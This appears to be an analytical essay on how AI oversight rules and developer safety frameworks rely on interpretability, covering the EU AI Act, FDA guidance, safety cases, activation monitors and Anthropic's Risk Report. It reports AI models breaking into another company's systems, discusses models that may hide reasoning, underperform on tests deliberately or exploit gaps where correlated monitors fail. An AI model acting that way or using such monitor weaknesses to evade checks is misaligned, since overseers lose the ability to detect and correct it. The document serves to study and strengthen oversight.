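In draft guidance published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI-enabled medical devices tell users how well a device performs and where it is unreliable, check that users understand this information, and monitor the device after sale. Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An explanation can therefore exempt a product from FDA review, although clinicians in experiments often missed errors even when they were given explanations.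 The exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients directly.

Basu and colleagues argue that the European and American rules rest on the premise that interpretability lets people correct errors as well as detect them. Article 14 doesn't depend on such a strong premise. A nurse who rejects a bad draft and writes a better one has addressed the fault without anyone editing the model's activations.

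### What developers have committed to

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. For models that might undermine human control, the framework proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It leaves open what to do once a model can reason effectively in ways the monitor can't follow. Reading the model's activations might work in that situation, but Google DeepMind hasn't committed to it.

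OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also bases its requirements on a model's capabilities. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks, and a "Critical" model needs such safeguards during development too. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

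OpenAI's newer monitoring system depends on activations much more directly. OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of tools by the more capable Astra. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

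Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments for managing catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports based partly on readings of model activations. It published the latest, *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

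| Framework | Main requirement | Role of activations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers can interpret the output and overseers can override it | None required; interpretation tools are a possible aid |
| FDA draft guidance | Makers inform users, test the device and monitor it | None required |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A safety case once a model reaches a critical level | A possible future safeguard |
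| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Sufficient safeguards for models above a capability threshold | None in the thresholds |
| OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026 | Staff pause activity they can't show to be harmless | Essential to the first stage |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | An argument that catastrophic risk is low | Supporting evidence |

### Safety cases

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. A safety case starts from a claim about a particular use of a system and breaks it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument for AI systems. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that other safeguards would stop it, that there are grounds to trust it not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Reading activations could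 support any of these arguments, but each needs different evidence.

Suppose the clinic's model mishandles 20% of emergencies. The clinic claims that 95% of messages pass through its probe, that the probe flags 90% of the mishandled emergencies it sees, and that nurses respond correctly to 80% of those flags. The share of emergencies that still go wrong is

20% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 6.3%

Improving the probe from 90% to 99% would lower this to about 5%, while improving the nurses' response from 80% to 95% would lower it to about 3.8%. Someone who saw only the probe's score might spend the money on the probe, even though improving the nurses' response would help more.

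Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer could make the same mistake by writing a safety case after it had decided to release a model.

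Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. She writes that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had run a probe for deception without knowing how much a low score should reassure anyone.

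### Six questions

In their checklist for interpretability researchers, Orgad and colleagues recommend choosing a specific problem, identifying who will use the result, proposing a concrete action, trying it, testing it in realistic settings, and judging it by its practical effects. An action counts only if people wouldn't have taken it without the insight from interpretability. They note that even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

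The checklist helps researchers do useful work. Someone judging a safety framework also needs to know how often the readings are wrong and what a developer does when they show nothing. Six questions cover most of this:

1. By which route is the reading supposed to make the model safer?
2. Has anyone tested the action, or only the reading?
3. What are the error rates at the threshold in use?
4. Does the method beat cheaper ones?
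5. Does it hold on new inputs and after retraining?
6. What does the developer conclude from a clean reading?

The route to error correction matters because evidence for one route doesn't apply to another. The triage study, for example, supports a framework in which nurses review flagged messages, but not one in which software repairs the replies.

Developers can test an action with a drill, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is specific enough for one. The company could stage harmless imitations of a breach without warning the staff on duty, then count how many the classifiers flag, how many alerts reach a person, and how often that person pauses the activity in time. Testing the classifiers alone wouldn't measure the last two.

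An AUROC doesn't give the error rates at a particular threshold, and even a sensitivity measured at that threshold may be based on very few real cases. If a probe caught all 12 hazards from real messages in the triage study, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI's August post gives no error rates for its classifiers.

Orgad and colleagues describe comparing interpretability methods only with one another as "grading on a curve." For a monitor based on interpretability, the obvious comparison is a classifier that reads the text. For policy, Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to lower the cost of monitoring and mitigation compared with blunt measures such as pausing deployment. Regulators should be careful with that test, because a tool can make it cheaper to keep a model running without providing more safety than a pause would.

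A probe can stop working when the model changes, so a framework should state which changes require a new test. This matters especially for OpenAI's system, which monitors models during training, while their weights are changing. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it keeps the classifiers accurate during training.

A developer would need to test a scan on about 300 known deceptive models, and catch them all, to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of such models. AuditBench has only 56 models with planted faults of any kind. Developers can learn more by monitoring a model after the first checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later monitored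 use. It concludes that staged deployment and live monitoring should become the main form of control, with tests before deployment as a supplement.

### When safeguards fail together

Developers often reply that no single check has to be perfect because they use several. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same things. If the first check misses a share m of failures, and the second misses a share c of those, then

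share that escapes both = m × c

If two checks each miss 10% of failures, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all failures go undetected. If the second instead misses half of those 100, 5% of all failures go undetected.

Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because the second check misses 100 of the 1,000 failures either way. In the correlated case, it misses 50 of the 100 failures that the first check missed, but only 50 (about 6%) of the 900 that the first check caught. A developer who tested it mostly on failures the first check had caught would think it excellent. The developer needs to test it on failures the first check missed, but a collection of 200 known failures would supply only about 20.

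The figures above assume that a flag from either check is enough to catch a failure. In a cascade, the second check runs only on what the first one flags, so a failure goes undetected if either check misses it.

| Arrangement of two checks that each miss 10% | Independent errors | Half of the first check's misses also escape the second |
|---|---|---|
| A flag from either check is enough | 1% escape | 5% escape |
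| The second check sees only what the first flags | 19% escape | 15% escape |

OpenAI's monitoring system is a cascade in which activation classifiers pass suspected breaches on to investigators. The investigators can dismiss false alarms, but they can't catch a breach that the classifiers missed unless another monitor flags it. A sensible design therefore sets a low threshold for the classifiers and accepts many false alarms from them.

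Checks tend to miss the same failures when developers train them on the same labels or test them on the same planted faults. They can also fail together because nobody switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised real-world risk, but said it made other unknown gaps more likely. If 2% of failures occur where no check is running, the share that escapes two otherwise independent checks rises from 1% to about 3%.

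### The AI Act under the six questions

Articles 13 and 14 rely on a person noticing a bad output and overriding it. The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against measures they set in advance, and to disclose its accuracy. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could supply an accurate system, clear instructions and a stop button without showing that nurses recognise the replies they should reject.

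The Act does fairly well on the remaining questions. It doesn't favour interpretability over cheaper methods. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and providers have to keep monitoring a system after sale. Neither article treats finding no problems in a model's activations as proof of safety.

The best defence of the Act is that it would still work if interpretability proved useless. It leaves the choice of method open because the same articles cover hospital triage, recruitment software and border control, and one test of oversight could hardly suit them all. It also names over-reliance on machines as a danger and requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. European standards bodies can add detailed tests later.

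This defence answers most of the criticism that the law puts too much faith in reading models. It doesn't show that the oversight works, because experiments have found that people often accept wrong answers even when they have explanations. Basu and colleagues want regulators to demand evidence for interpretability tools, and the same evidence makes sense for any form of oversight, including a nurse who reads drafts without tools. A standard for triage systems could require a trial like the clinic's and cap the share of dangerous drafts that overseers let through.

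### Anthropic's Risk Report under the six questions

Anthropic's August report comes closer to a safety case. Its section on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic divides the main risk into three parts. One is misalignment it already knows about, another is unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and the third is unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part,

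expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards don't prevent

Eight claims support the conclusion that the risk is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. Others are that unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the other two kinds of misalignment.

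Several of these lines of defence depend on Claim 1. If a model can hide what it is doing, Anthropic's tests are more likely to miss its misalignment, and so are the monitors meant to limit the damage. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the first did. In a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if widespread misalignment has gone undetected, the developer is unlikely to have guarded against it.

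The argument that monitors would catch a misaligned model has a similar weakness. Anthropic reasons that a model would probably need many attempts to do serious harm, that many of these would happen where monitors are running, and that the monitors would catch at least one. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But suppose it catches 60% of attempts of one kind and none of another, and a model makes only one kind of attempt, with either kind equally likely. The average detection rate is still 30%, but the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is only about 50%, because repeated attempts don't help if the monitor can't detect that kind. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, given that it found its models' attacks on real systems only by searching old transcripts after OpenAI's incident.

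Readings of activations are supporting evidence here. The main evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and of disguising their actions. A model that recognised those tests might do badly on purpose, but Mowshowitz thinks the evidence from natural language autoencoders gives some reassurance about this. The readings therefore help to decide whether to use a model, and the question about clean readings matters most.

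The later system card for Mythos 5.2 shows that such readings still leave much unresolved. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

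That is a case of testing the reading but not the action. The score also requires the judge to decide that awareness influenced a choice, and Karvonen and colleagues found such tools poor at supporting causal conclusions of this kind. Anthropic could measure the effect by steering the model during the audit, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking any of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz's summary is that the review questions the method but affirms that the risk is low. METR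 had seen more in March, when it reviewed an earlier report and Anthropic also supplied other materials (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Reviewers who see only the written argument can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but they can't rerun a probe or look for transcripts that the developer left out.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Such a team might be able to measure error rates itself, including how often the monitors and the activation readings miss the same failures.

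The strongest defence of the August report is that its conclusion doesn't depend on any one reading. Anthropic combined behavioural tests, experience with earlier models, monitoring and interpretability, and stated its claims clearly enough for critics to challenge each one. It listed undetected covert capabilities and evaluation awareness among the limitations. Although its claims together implied a very low risk, it settled on "low" to allow for mistakes in the argument. It also revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low after finding the gap in its filters. These disclosures suggest that Anthropic wasn't only trying to reassure the public.

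That is a reasonable defence for the models the report covers, but it will be harder to repeat. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at unwritten reasoning, which weakens the kind of evidence Claim 1 mainly rests on. Future reports may have to rely more on activations to compensate. Anthropic would then need to publish how often its readings miss a model known to be hiding something, and how many such models it tested.
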